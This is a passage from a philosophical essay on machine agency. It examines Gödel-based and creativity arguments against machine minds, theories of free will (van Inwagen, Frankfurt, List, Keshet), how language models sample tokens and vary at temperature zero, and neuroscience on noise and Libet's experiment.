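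Paul Benacerraf had raised the same difficulty for human beings in "Mathematical Truth" (1973). We normally know about things because they affect us, as a dog does when light from it reaches our eyes. If numbers are outside space and time, they can't affect anything, and it is hard to explain how anyone could know that there are infinitely many primes. Benacerraf concluded that our best account of what mathematics is about does not fit our best account of knowledge, not that people lack mathematical knowledge.

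A soul doesn't remove the difficulty, because if numbers cannot affect anything, they cannot affect a soul either. Menuge could reply that a soul can perceive numbers without being affected by them. But then knowledge does not require interaction, and a computer's inability to interact with numbers does not show that it cannot know anything about them.

Philosophers have proposed other solutions, such as denying that mathematics is about abstract objects or holding that to know a mathematical truth is to be able to prove it. Neither solution excludes machines. Menuge's argument works only if computers need interaction for knowledge but souls do not, and he gives no independent reason for this difference.

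### The Gödel argument

J. R. Lucas thought that a mathematical theorem could settle whether minds are machines. In "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), he used one that Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from the axioms. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

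Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes enough arithmetic, a sentence G that is true if and only if F cannot prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which amounts to proving that G is false. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true.

Lucas's argument, which Roger Penrose later developed in two books, is roughly this:

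1. Whatever a machine can prove in arithmetic, some formal system F can prove.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So no machine is equivalent to a human mathematician.

The third premise is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, we would have to know that F is consistent, and Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

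Suppose a mathematician is a machine, and F is the formal system that matches what she can prove. She can prove that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G is true, but she cannot prove that F is consistent, so she cannot prove G. She would notice nothing unusual about her own reasoning. She could still see that the corresponding sentences for many simpler systems are true, as mathematicians do, but those sentences are also provable in F. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared, in reply to an earlier argument of the same kind.

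Lucas answered that an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people reject contradictions when they find them. But a person can remove every contradiction she finds without knowing that none are left. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, regarded the axioms of his system as laws of logic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to show him that they led to a contradiction.

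Penrose's more elaborate version, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), assumes that we know our own mathematical reasoning is sound. David Chalmers replied that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not we are machines. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously from his theorems that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. He believed the first, but he did not think that the theorems proved it.

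The argument also applies poorly to language models. A model that sometimes contradicts itself does not behave like a consistent formal system, and Gödel's theorem does not limit which truths a fallible machine can state. Turing made this point about fallible machines in 1947.

### Whether machines only recombine

Gödel's proof appears again in Menuge's argument about creativity, as an example of something a machine could not have discovered. He uses Margaret Boden's distinction between combining existing ideas, exploring a space of possibilities that others have defined, and transforming that space by changing one of its basic assumptions. Menuge argues that physical systems learn only from what they have encountered, so they can only combine and extrapolate, and that any apparent leap must come from the people who supplied the material.

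Menuge's human examples support him less than they seem to. Leonardo da Vinci designed a flying machine when none existed, but by Menuge's own account he combined the idea of flying creatures with the idea of machines. Jules Verne's airship applies the idea of a ship to the air. Einstein did abandon Newton's assumption about space, but he used a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had worked out in the previous century. If these count as more than recombination, we need a definition of recombination that excludes them without assuming that machines cannot do the same.

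Menuge also cites an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in which a language model was repeatedly trained on its own output. By the ninth generation, a text about English architecture had turned into repetitions about jackrabbits. He infers that models depend on people for coherent information. But the models in that experiment had no way of telling good output from bad. A chess program can learn from games against itself because the rules decide who has won. Mathematics has a similar check when a program can verify a proof, so the experiment is weak evidence about what machines can discover there.

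### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult maths problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote the problems in its hardest tier, Tier 4, to be as hard as research, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems. Astra later solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved.

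Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, declared Tier 4 saturated, so this result does not depend on OpenAI's word. But in June 2026 Epoch AI revised the benchmark, addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 problems also differ from open problems because their writers knew the answers. A correct answer is evidence of great skill, but it is not a discovery and may come without a proof.

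OpenAI has since also claimed discoveries. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) mentions a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros. This function is closely connected to the prime numbers. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special class of objects.

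Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can rerun the check, so nobody has to trust the model or OpenAI about whether the steps are valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had hardly any time to examine them. For now, the FrontierMath score is much better established than the claims about famous problems.

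If most of the new theorems are correct, that would refute the claim that machines can only repeat or rearrange what people have already proved. It would not by itself show insight in Menuge's sense, because a machine can find a proof without understanding why the theorem is true. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, by deriving one equation after another until it reached the one it needed. In principle, a program could find every provable theorem by working through all possible proofs in order of length.

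Nobody could find hundreds of difficult proofs that way, because the number of possible proofs grows too quickly. A model that succeeds in many areas must be choosing promising steps somehow. To find out whether it understands a proof, mathematicians could test it much as they test students, by asking it to explain which assumption the proof depends on, predict what happens when that assumption changes, and apply the same idea to a problem that looks quite different.

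Proofs of existing conjectures are also a limited test of the creativity that Menuge denies to machines, because people posed most of those conjectures and defined the terms in them. A machine would provide more direct evidence against him if it introduced a new concept that mathematicians then found worth using, as they did with Riemann's geometry. It usually takes years to see whether a new concept is worth using.

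## What free will requires

According to the argument against machine agency, an agent must also choose freely. So far, a choice has counted as free if it was up to the person who made it. The main dispute is whether a choice can be up to someone when the past and the laws of nature already settle what she will do. If it can, a computer might choose freely even though its present state fixes its next one. Otherwise, people choose freely only if the past does not settle everything they do.

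### The consequence argument

In *The Powers of Rational Beings* (2009), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen compares time to a garden of forking paths. A person has free will if more than one path is sometimes open to her when she decides what to do. Determinism is the thesis that the present state of the world and the laws of nature allow only one future. If determinism is true and God returned the universe to its exact state at noon on 11 March 1893, both world wars would happen again in every detail.

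Van Inwagen calls a fact untouchable if no human being could ever have done anything about it, whatever they knew and however lucky they were. It is an untouchable fact that 317 is a prime number, and that there were once dinosaurs. Applied to the woman in Lisbon who bought a ticket to Oslo, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The state of the world ten million years ago is an untouchable fact.
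2. If determinism is true, it follows from the laws of nature that if the world was in that state then, the woman buys the ticket now. This conditional is also an untouchable fact, because nobody can change the laws or what follows from them.
3. If p is an untouchable fact, and "if p, then q" is an untouchable fact, then q is an untouchable fact too.
4. So if determinism is true, it is an untouchable fact that the woman buys the ticket.

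The same reasoning applies to everything anyone has ever done, because none of it depends on the ticket. Philosophers call it the consequence argument because it treats our actions as consequences of the distant past and the laws of nature.

*The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (van Inwagen, 1975) gives an earlier version of the argument, about a judge who could have prevented an execution by raising his hand, but kept it down after calm deliberation. If determinism is true, the state of the world before his birth and the laws of physics together entail that he kept it down. He could therefore have raised it only if he could have made either a truth about the past or a law of physics false. He could not change the past, and no one can make a law of physics false. If a physicist could build a machine that sent protons faster than light, "nothing travels faster than light" would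 not be a law, even if she never built it. Van Inwagen concludes that, if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand.

*Discussion of Peter Van Inwagen's "The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism"* objects that words like "could" change their meaning during van Inwagen's argument. Suppose someone reasons that Abraham Lincoln wasn't honest, because an honest man couldn't have pocketed someone else's penny and Lincoln could have, since he wasn't paralysed. The conclusion doesn't follow, because "couldn't" refers to character and "could" to physical ability.

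David Lewis made a more exact objection in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981). He agreed that the judge had no power to break a law of nature, but he thought the judge was still able to raise his hand. If the judge had raised it, some law would have failed to hold shortly beforehand. A compatibilist needs only this weaker ability. Van Inwagen's defenders find it almost as strange as the power to break a law, since the judge could use it only if something outside his control had gone differently.

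### Compatibilists, libertarians and sceptics

Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true, so they usually reject the principle in step 3. On an older version of their view, a future is open to someone if she would bring it about if she chose to. A prisoner can't leave a locked cell, because she would fail even if she chose to leave. The woman in Lisbon could have stayed at home, because she would have done so if she had chosen to. This also explains why it makes sense to threaten people with punishment for stealing but not for falling. A threat can prevent a theft by changing what someone chooses, but it can't prevent a fall that would happen whatever she chose.

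Van Inwagen expects today's compatibilists to find this version defective. Someone terrified of flying would buy a plane ticket if she chose to, but her fear may prevent her from making that choice. Many compatibilists therefore look at how a choice comes about. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require it to come from a mechanism that responds to reasons. A person's choice to fly meets this requirement if, for example, she would have stayed at home on learning that the airport was closed. A deterministic process can respond to reasons in this way.

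Libertarians about free will accept the consequence argument and conclude that determinism is false, at least for some human decisions. This is compatible with quantum mechanics, which most physicists understand as indeterministic. But according to the luck objection, an undetermined event in the brain may not be up to anyone. Van Inwagen imagines Jane, who is deciding whether to confess a lie. A pulse in her brain is approaching a fork. If it goes left she will confess, if it goes right she will keep silent, and nothing beforehand determines which way it goes. Jane then seems to have no more say in what she does than in how a coin lands.

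Some libertarians answer that Jane herself, not any event inside her, makes the pulse go left, and that she could have made it go right. They call this agent causation. Critics ask what it adds to saying that Jane decided to confess, and whether it was up to her that she caused her decision. Defenders reply to the first question that it is just as hard to say what causation adds when one event causes another. To the second, they reply that whenever Jane causes something, she also causes her causing of it, and so on without end. Van Inwagen thinks determinism would rule out free will, but he says he does not understand agent causation and that anyone who appeals to it here explains "a mystery by a mystery".

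Sceptics deny that anyone has free will. Some of them think it is impossible whether or not determinism is true, because we would have no alternatives if it were true and our choices would be a matter of luck if it were false. Van Inwagen takes this possibility seriously but doubts that anyone could live by it. Suppose you are in a room with one door and hear a click that may have been the lock. He thinks you could no longer deliberate about whether to leave, only about whether to try the door. If he is right, a person who believed that only one course was ever open to her could never deliberate.

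The example of the locked door is less convincing than it looks, because a locked door makes a decision to leave fail and determinism doesn't make decisions fail. The woman in Lisbon can believe that the past settles which ticket she will buy and still compare the fares, because she doesn't know which ticket it will be and comparing them helps determine which one she buys.

In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, asked academic philosophers which of these views they accepted or leaned towards:

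| View | Is free will possible if determinism is true? | Do people have it? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | Yes | Usually yes | 59.2% |
| Libertarianism | No | Yes | 18.8% |
| No free will | Usually no | No | 11.2% |
| Other answers | – | – | 11.4% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because people could choose more than one answer. Only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers in the target group completed the survey, so those who replied may not be typical. The survey's results page, PhilPapers' *Free will*, shows that support for compatibilism rose from 59% in 2009 to 63% in 2020 across similar groups of departments. Only a minority of the philosophers who replied think free will and determinism are incompatible, though Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that the survey is a guide to the truth.

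### Frankfurt's case against alternatives

In 1975, van Inwagen wrote that almost all philosophers thought people were responsible for an act only if they could have avoided it. Harry Frankfurt had already challenged this view in "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969). He imagined that Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not interfere. Black watches Jones make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him decide in favour, for instance by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

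Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him. But Black played no part in what happened, so his presence doesn't seem to excuse Jones. Frankfurt concluded that people can be responsible without having alternatives, and that their responsibility depends on why they acted.

Robert Kane and David Widerker asked how Black could know what Jones was about to decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, then it is already determined, and a libertarian will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide differently at the last moment, so he has an alternative. Other philosophers have designed cases to avoid this problem, but these have not convinced everyone.

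Daniel Dennett reached the same conclusion as Frankfurt using the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett thought we regard Luther's stand as free even if he meant this literally. List replies that Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

If Frankfurt is right, a machine's lack of alternatives doesn't rule out its acting freely. The booking program, in the same state, could not have bought a different ticket, but Jones could not have decided differently either. A critic who thinks only Jones acted freely would have to show that his decision came from him in a way that the purchase did not come from the program.

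### Infinite loops and active power

In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, Menuge defends a form of agent causation. He holds that machines are passive, whether or not they include a random element, whereas people have an active power to redirect themselves because they are single, enduring beings.

One of his arguments concerns infinite loops, which are instructions that never come to an end, such as "Step 1: go to step 1". A colleague of Menuge's put one in the index of a book. The entry for infinite loops refers the reader to vicious circles, and the entry for vicious circles refers her back. Readers soon notice and give up, but a program normally goes on until a user or the operating system stops it. An engineer can add an error handler, a piece of code that ends the program if, for example, a value that should be changing stays the same. Menuge replies with a point he takes from J. R. Lucas:

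1. A machine's instructions define it, so a machine with different instructions is a different machine.
2. If machine M is stuck in a loop that it cannot detect, adding an error handler produces a different machine, M*.
3. So M never becomes aware of its own loop, and M* may have other loops that it cannot detect.
4. A person can notice that she is in a loop and leave it while remaining the same person.
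5. So people are not machines.

Menuge's argument depends on whether the being that leaves the loop is the same one that was in it. He doesn't rely on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop, because he accepts that people can't always tell either.

Menuge's argument uses one standard of identity for machines and another for people. If new instructions make a new machine, then a child who learns to check her sums should become a new thinker. If she is the same child because her body and memories continue, then a laptop is also the same laptop after an update. Menuge is right that thinking new thoughts does not produce a different thinker, but opening a new document does not produce a different computer either. New instructions are more like a new habit of thinking, and a person who acquires one is still the same person.

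Even the strict standard does not support Menuge's conclusion. Most computers store their programs in the same memory as their data, and the fixed part of the machine carries out the instructions stored there. A program can therefore write an error handler into memory without changing the fixed part. On Lucas's definition, this is still the same machine in a new state. An engineer could also build in a counter from the start that stops the machine after ten thousand repetitions, much as a bored reader gives up on the index.

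Menuge denies that a person could be a basic machine with a supervisor on top, because he thinks consciousness has no separable parts. But the ability to abandon a rule seems to depend on particular parts of the brain. In 1963, the neuropsychologist Brenda Milner reported that patients with frontal lobe damage often kept sorting cards by a rule that no longer worked, even though they were told after each card that they were wrong. Menuge could say that the soul acts through the frontal lobes, but he would then need other evidence for a soul.

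### The evidence from therapy

Menuge also looks for evidence of active power in psychology. He argues that at a noisy party he can decide to listen to one friend and ignore everyone else, whereas a computer with given instructions must process the same data in the same way. But a computer can process the same data differently if its internal state has changed, and Menuge's interest in his friend is part of his own internal state.

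In an experiment published in 2002, Kevin Ochsner and colleagues showed people disturbing pictures. On some trials participants attended to their natural reaction, and on others they tried to see the picture more neutrally. Menuge reports that this reappraisal weakened their emotional response and reduced activity in brain regions associated with emotion. He anticipates the objection that new instructions had changed the participants' "program", and replies that instructions in therapy work only if the patient decides to follow them. That may be true, but the two sides disagree about whether the decision is itself a process in the brain.

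Menuge's other example is the work of Jeffrey Schwartz, a psychiatrist at the University of California, Los Angeles, with people who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. They felt repeated urges to do things they knew were unnecessary, such as locking a door they had just locked. Schwartz taught them to recognise the urge as part of the disorder, distance themselves from it and turn their attention to something else. According to Menuge, brain scans showed changes after ten weeks, and the patients' willpower was critical to the treatment.

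If agent causation is correct, the patient herself changed her brain, and her effort was more than an event in it. If the brain regulates itself, her effort was a process in one part of the brain that changed other parts. Either way, we would expect the brain to change after the effort and patients to do better when they try harder, so the scans do not favour agent causation. Ochsner's experiment also found increased activity in the prefrontal cortex during reappraisal, as we would expect if this part of the brain were regulating others.

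The change isn't a distinctive sign of willpower either. In 1992, Lewis Baxter, Schwartz and colleagues found a similar change in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, whether patients had improved with behaviour therapy or the drug fluoxetine. To support agent causation, researchers would need to find effort that no earlier brain activity could account for, and no scanner can measure the brain closely enough to show that.

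Menuge objects that no physical description of the brain implies that the brain is conscious or has purposes, so describing how one part regulates another leaves out the conscious effort. This may be a serious problem for materialism, but it doesn't depend on whether the therapy works.

The therapy also creates a problem for the loop argument. Menuge says the disorder is close to an infinite loop in the brain, but these patients already knew the door was locked, and noticing the loop did not free them. They needed a therapist to teach them a method, which is much like the outside help he says a machine needs. No one thinks the patients became different people when they learned it.

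The luck objection applies to active power too. Suppose a patient has two possible futures, and her history, reasons and effort are exactly the same in both. In one she turns away from the door, and in the other she locks it again. We can't explain the difference by saying that she caused it, because she was the same in both until that moment. Menuge objects that random machines cannot change the odds of their next state, so he has to explain how a person can. If he says that her reasons change the odds, a compatibilist can say the same.

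### List's three conditions

List looks for free will in what explains a system's behaviour. On his account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

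He tests causal control with two questions. When he votes by raising his arm, would he have kept it down if he had not intended to vote? Would he still have raised it in slightly different circumstances, with the same intention? If both answers are yes, the intention controlled the movement. A knee reflex fails the test because the leg kicks whatever the patient intends.

Engineers could ask the same questions about the booking system. Would it have bought a different ticket without the goal of finding the cheapest fare? With that goal, would it still have bought the cheapest ticket if the website had listed the flights in a different order? A system that always buys the first ticket on the list fails, even if the first ticket happens to be the cheapest. An experiment can reveal causal control, but not Menuge's active power.

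It is harder to test whether a system has alternative possibilities. List argues that when we explain a choice by goals, we assume there were options, because we are asking why the system bought Friday's ticket rather than Saturday's. He holds that these options are real at the level at which we describe agents, even if the circuits allow only one next state. But a useful explanation can assume something false, as when sailors navigate by treating the stars as points on a turning sphere. List can reply that astronomers have a better account of the stars, whereas we have no better way to explain most of what people do.

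List attributes free will only if an explanation in terms of choice is clearly better than one without it, so he excludes thermostats and simple chess programs. The rule makes sense for a thermostat but may not exclude a strong chess program, which, like AlphaGo's network, may have no short description that doesn't mention winning. List also says that if a system is too complex for us to explain in any other way in practice, the case for its having free will is as good as it is for humans. But it would be odd for a system's free will to depend on how much we can calculate, especially since List wants free will to be a real feature of the system. He could say that our limits affect only the evidence for free will, but then he needs another account of what makes a system free.

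List leaves open whether any current AI system meets his conditions. The philosopher Frank Martela has used List's approach to argue that agents built on LLMs already have "functional free will". List dislikes that phrase because it suggests there is a superior, physical kind.

List also separates free will from consciousness, which is having experiences. A being could in principle make and control choices without experiencing anything, or have experiences without controlling anything. Calì (2023), in *The cognitive capacity of free will*, holds that AI cannot reproduce human freedom. He argues that a machine is not aware of what it is doing, does not decide which activities to perform, and can't explain why it chose one course over another. On List's account, the lack of awareness would not by itself rule out free will. LLMs readily explain their choices, but their explanations may not describe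 what produced those choices. People's explanations can be wrong in the same way. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their behaviour that had little to do with its causes.

List's conditions for free will distinguish between cases that judges care about, such as a planned crime and harm done while sleepwalking. A defender of the argument against machine agency may still object that the conditions are too easy to meet, since List thinks that great apes probably have free will and that suitably organised corporations arguably do. But anyone who wants a stronger condition has to show that people meet it.

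### Whether language models own their commitments

Keshet agrees with compatibilists that free will does not require determinism to be false, but he denies that LLMs have it. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, he argues as follows:

1. Only an agent that makes commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To make commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, so that its states mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own.
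3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. LLMs have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own.
5. So LLMs are not morally responsible for anything.

Keshet contrasts someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver is the author of what she does because it expresses a course of action she has committed herself to. Keshet says that an LLM produces each token from learned probabilities, and that selecting one at random doesn't make the model its author. A "reasoning" model may generate several solutions and pick the most frequent one, but he thinks it does not weigh them as competing reasons.

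Part of his case rests on the claim that models learn to predict the next token of existing text, and that sampling plays no part until training is over. This leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own attempts at a task and the training program makes successful ones more likely. A model's actions therefore depend on more than patterns in human writing, though this does not show that the model owns them.

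According to Keshet, a person who intends to keep a promise can tell whether she has succeeded, and can acknowledge the commitment as her own or repudiate it. Keshet doesn't discuss agents that keep a plan and revise it. When the agent that repairs software traces a failed test to a change it made an hour earlier and undoes that change, it at least behaves as if it could do something similar. Keshet also mentions a model that defends keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two. An agent with a record of both conversations could notice the contradiction and settle on one answer.

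Researchers could test how much such a plan resembles a commitment. They could secretly change a step and see whether the agent objects, insert another agent's actions into its log and ask which ones it performed, or offer it an easier task and see whether it finishes the first. Failure would support Keshet's claim that the agent does not take actions as its own. If the agent passed, he could still say that it only simulates commitment because nothing means anything to it. His argument would then depend on intrinsic intentionality, which he defends largely with Searle's Chinese room and the problem of connecting symbols to the world.

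A better reason to doubt that the agent is committed to anything may be that its plan can be deleted or copied. If the woman in Lisbon promises to visit a friend and forgets, she is still bound and her friend can reproach her, but if a user deletes the agent's plan, there may be nothing left to hold the agent to. An operator can also start ten copies of the agent with the same plan, and it is unclear whether one commitment then becomes ten. Engineers could protect the plan and limit copying, though, so this reason would not apply to every machine.

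Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, a machine might still act without being responsible, as a toddler does when she throws her cup. List also treats responsibility as a separate question, because he thinks it requires the capacity for moral thought as well as free will. He thinks other animals largely lack this capacity. Keshet leaves responsibility for LLMs with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. That could be right even if the systems are agents, just as an owner may have to pay for the damage her dog has done.

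### The consequence for the argument

A sceptic about free will, such as Sapolsky, thinks that neither the woman nor the booking system has it. If the argument's first premise is right and human agency depends on free choice, the sceptic must conclude that no human is an agent. A sceptic who finds this absurd can say that people act without free will, but then machines' lack of free will does not show that they cannot act.

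A compatibilist can't deny that machines choose just because their program, input and state fix their output. She may still deny it on grounds other than determinism. She might argue that machines do not respond to reasons, that their goals belong to someone else, or that their states mean nothing to them. A machine that responded to reasons as well as people do would be a counterexample to the first argument.

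Libertarians can still say that ordinary computers are determined and people are not. But a computer with a random element is not determined either, so they also have to explain why an undetermined human choice is more than luck, and why nobody could build a machine that makes such choices. Menuge's loops and brain scans explain neither point. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, fewer than one philosopher in five accepted or leaned towards the libertarian view that this contrast depends on.

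## Determinism in computers and in brains

Libertarians who contrast people with computers make a claim about the physical world. Engineers can check it for computers, and neuroscientists have tried to check it for brains. Their results are easy to misread because "deterministic" has several meanings.

### Four meanings of "deterministic"

People who call a system deterministic may mean any of these:

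- It has one possible next state: this is the sense the word has had so far.
- It is predictable: someone can work out in advance what it will do.
- Someone programmed it: a designer settled beforehand what it would do in each situation.
- It is inflexible: it does the same thing whatever the circumstances.

A music box is deterministic in all four senses. The pins on its cylinder fix the next note, anyone who knows the tune can predict it, a maker placed the pins, and it plays the same tune at a wedding and a funeral. In other cases the senses come apart:

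| Example | One next state | Predictable | Programmed | Inflexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong chess program | Yes | Not by its opponents | Only in part | No |
| Sweet dispenser that picks a colour by radioactive decay | No, on the usual view of quantum physics | Only on average | Yes | Yes |
| Man who never orders alcohol | Unknown | Yes | No | No |

Each state of a chess program fixes the next, but its designers usually can't predict its every move by studying the board. Anyone who could do that could play as well as the program does. Friends of List, who avoids alcohol, can predict what he will order because they know what he likes, and he sees no reason to conclude that he doesn't choose his drinks.

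Premise 2 of the argument against machine agency uses only the first sense, while allowing for chance. Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything was closer to the third sense, and Descartes's view that a machine needs a separate organ for every task was closer to the fourth. Neither objection follows from premise 2, because a system that has only one possible next state at each step may still surprise its designers and adjust to situations they never considered.

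### How a language model picks a token

An LLM first gives each token in its vocabulary a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature. If s is a token's score and T is the temperature, the formula is:

probability of a token = e^(s/T) / (the sum of e^(s/T) over all tokens)

Suppose that only three tokens can follow "She booked a flight to":

| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
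|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Rome | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Lima | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The software picks a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 gives "Oslo", a number from 0.67 to 0.91 gives "Rome", and anything higher gives "Lima". A lower temperature makes the token with the highest score more likely to be picked, so a draw of 0.8 gives "Rome" at temperature 1 but "Oslo" at temperature 0.5.

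The numbers used in the draw usually come from a formula that calculates each one from earlier ones, starting with a number called the seed, so they are not random in the physical sense. With the same seed and exactly the same arithmetic, the software draws the same numbers and produces the same text. At temperature zero, it always takes the token with the highest score, so it needs no draw.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

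Users who set the temperature to zero still get different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study from an AI company, explains why. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. An LLM adds long lists of numbers to score each token, so a different order can change the scores slightly.

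The order varied mainly because of other users. A server handles several people's requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and its software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Many engineers had thought the order varied because a chip's many processors finish their work at unpredictable moments. But when the researchers multiplied the same large tables of numbers a thousand times on such a chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

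The researchers asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all thousand answers came out identical. In a test with a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

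The server has only one possible next state if we count everyone's requests as its input. A user who sees only her own request cannot predict the answer, even at temperature zero.

### Why chance is not choice

This variation does not make the model any freer. The model and the question about Feynman were the same each time, and only the rounding differed. If the woman in Lisbon had picked Friday's flight only because of how many other people were using the airline's website at that moment, we would not call her choice freer.

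A truly random source would give the machine no more control because, as Menuge points out, the machine cannot change the odds. If an engineer replaced the formula that draws the numbers with a device that counts radioactive decays, the probabilities for "Oslo", "Rome" and "Lima" would stay the same, and readers could not tell from the text which source was used.

Chance does not rule out choice either. A person choosing between two equally good flights may toss a coin, but she still decides whether to toss it and whether to accept the result. Likewise, breaking a tie at random does not prevent a booking program from choosing. Whether it chooses depends on how it compared the fares, and a pseudo-random number would break the tie as well as a truly random one.

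### Noise and quantum effects in the brain

Neuroscientists call variation in nerve cells "noise" when they cannot attribute it to a stimulus or a task. The cells have plenty of it. Heat makes the channels in their membranes open and close irregularly. When an impulse reaches a synapse, the junction with the next cell, it often fails to release any of the chemical that would carry the signal across.

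How noisy a neuron looks also depends on its input. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski sent current into neurons from the cortex of rats. With a constant current, the timing of the later impulses differed from one trial to the next. With a fluctuating current, more like what neurons receive in a living brain, the same neurons repeated the timing of their impulses to within about a millisecond. But small disturbances can spread. In 2010, Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra impulse in one neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra impulses among the neurons it connects to.

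Noise in the brain does not show that a brain has more than one possible next state. Some of the noise comes from heat, which is the motion of molecules, and in classical physics the positions and speeds of all the molecules would fix every collision. Neuroscientists call activity noise when they cannot predict it, so noise bears on the second meaning of "deterministic" (predictable) and not directly on the first (having only one possible next state).

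Quantum mechanics offers better candidates for undetermined events. List's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* gives the example of a particle of light that hits a half-transparent mirror and has a 50% chance of passing through. On the standard interpretation, nothing in the history of the universe determines whether it will. On rival interpretations, hidden facts about the particle determine this in advance. Experiments have not decided between all of these interpretations, so physicists cannot yet say whether the world is deterministic at the most fundamental level.

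Even if physics is not deterministic, undetermined events would have to affect which nerve impulses occur and what people do. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, notes that there is little consensus about how far living things amplify quantum events in this way. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a nerve cell could remain in a quantum combination of firing and not firing for only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, tiny tubes inside the cell, the figure was about a ten-trillionth of a second. Both times are far shorter than the thousandths of a second that cells take to act. This is a serious problem for Penrose's proposal that the brain thinks using lasting quantum states in the microtubules. It leaves open whether a single chance event sometimes tips a cell into firing, because that would not require a lasting quantum state.

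### Libet's experiment and Schurger's reinterpretation

Sceptics about free will often appeal to an experiment that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. Participants watched a dot circle a clock face, flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, and then reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of activity called the readiness potential. On average, it began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but participants reported feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before. Many readers concluded that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of the decision.

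In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a different explanation of the readiness potential. In their model, brain activity drifts up and down at random, with a weak push from the person's general intention to move at some point, and a movement begins when the activity reaches a threshold. The readiness potential is too faint to see in a single recording, so researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. This selects stretches in which activity happened to be rising, so the average rises steadily even if nothing at the start of the rise made a movement certain. The average water level in the days before a river's floods would rise in the same way.

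The researchers tested the model by interrupting people with a sudden sound and telling them to move at once. If the drift is real, people should react fastest when it happens to be close to the threshold already, and the recordings fitted this prediction.

If Schurger and his colleagues are right, the start of the build-up is not an unconscious decision, and Libet's timing does not show that the brain decides before the person does. But their model does not show that the movement was free or undetermined. The random drift stands for whatever activity the researchers could not track, and a simulation of the model works equally well with pseudo-random numbers generated deterministically from a seed.

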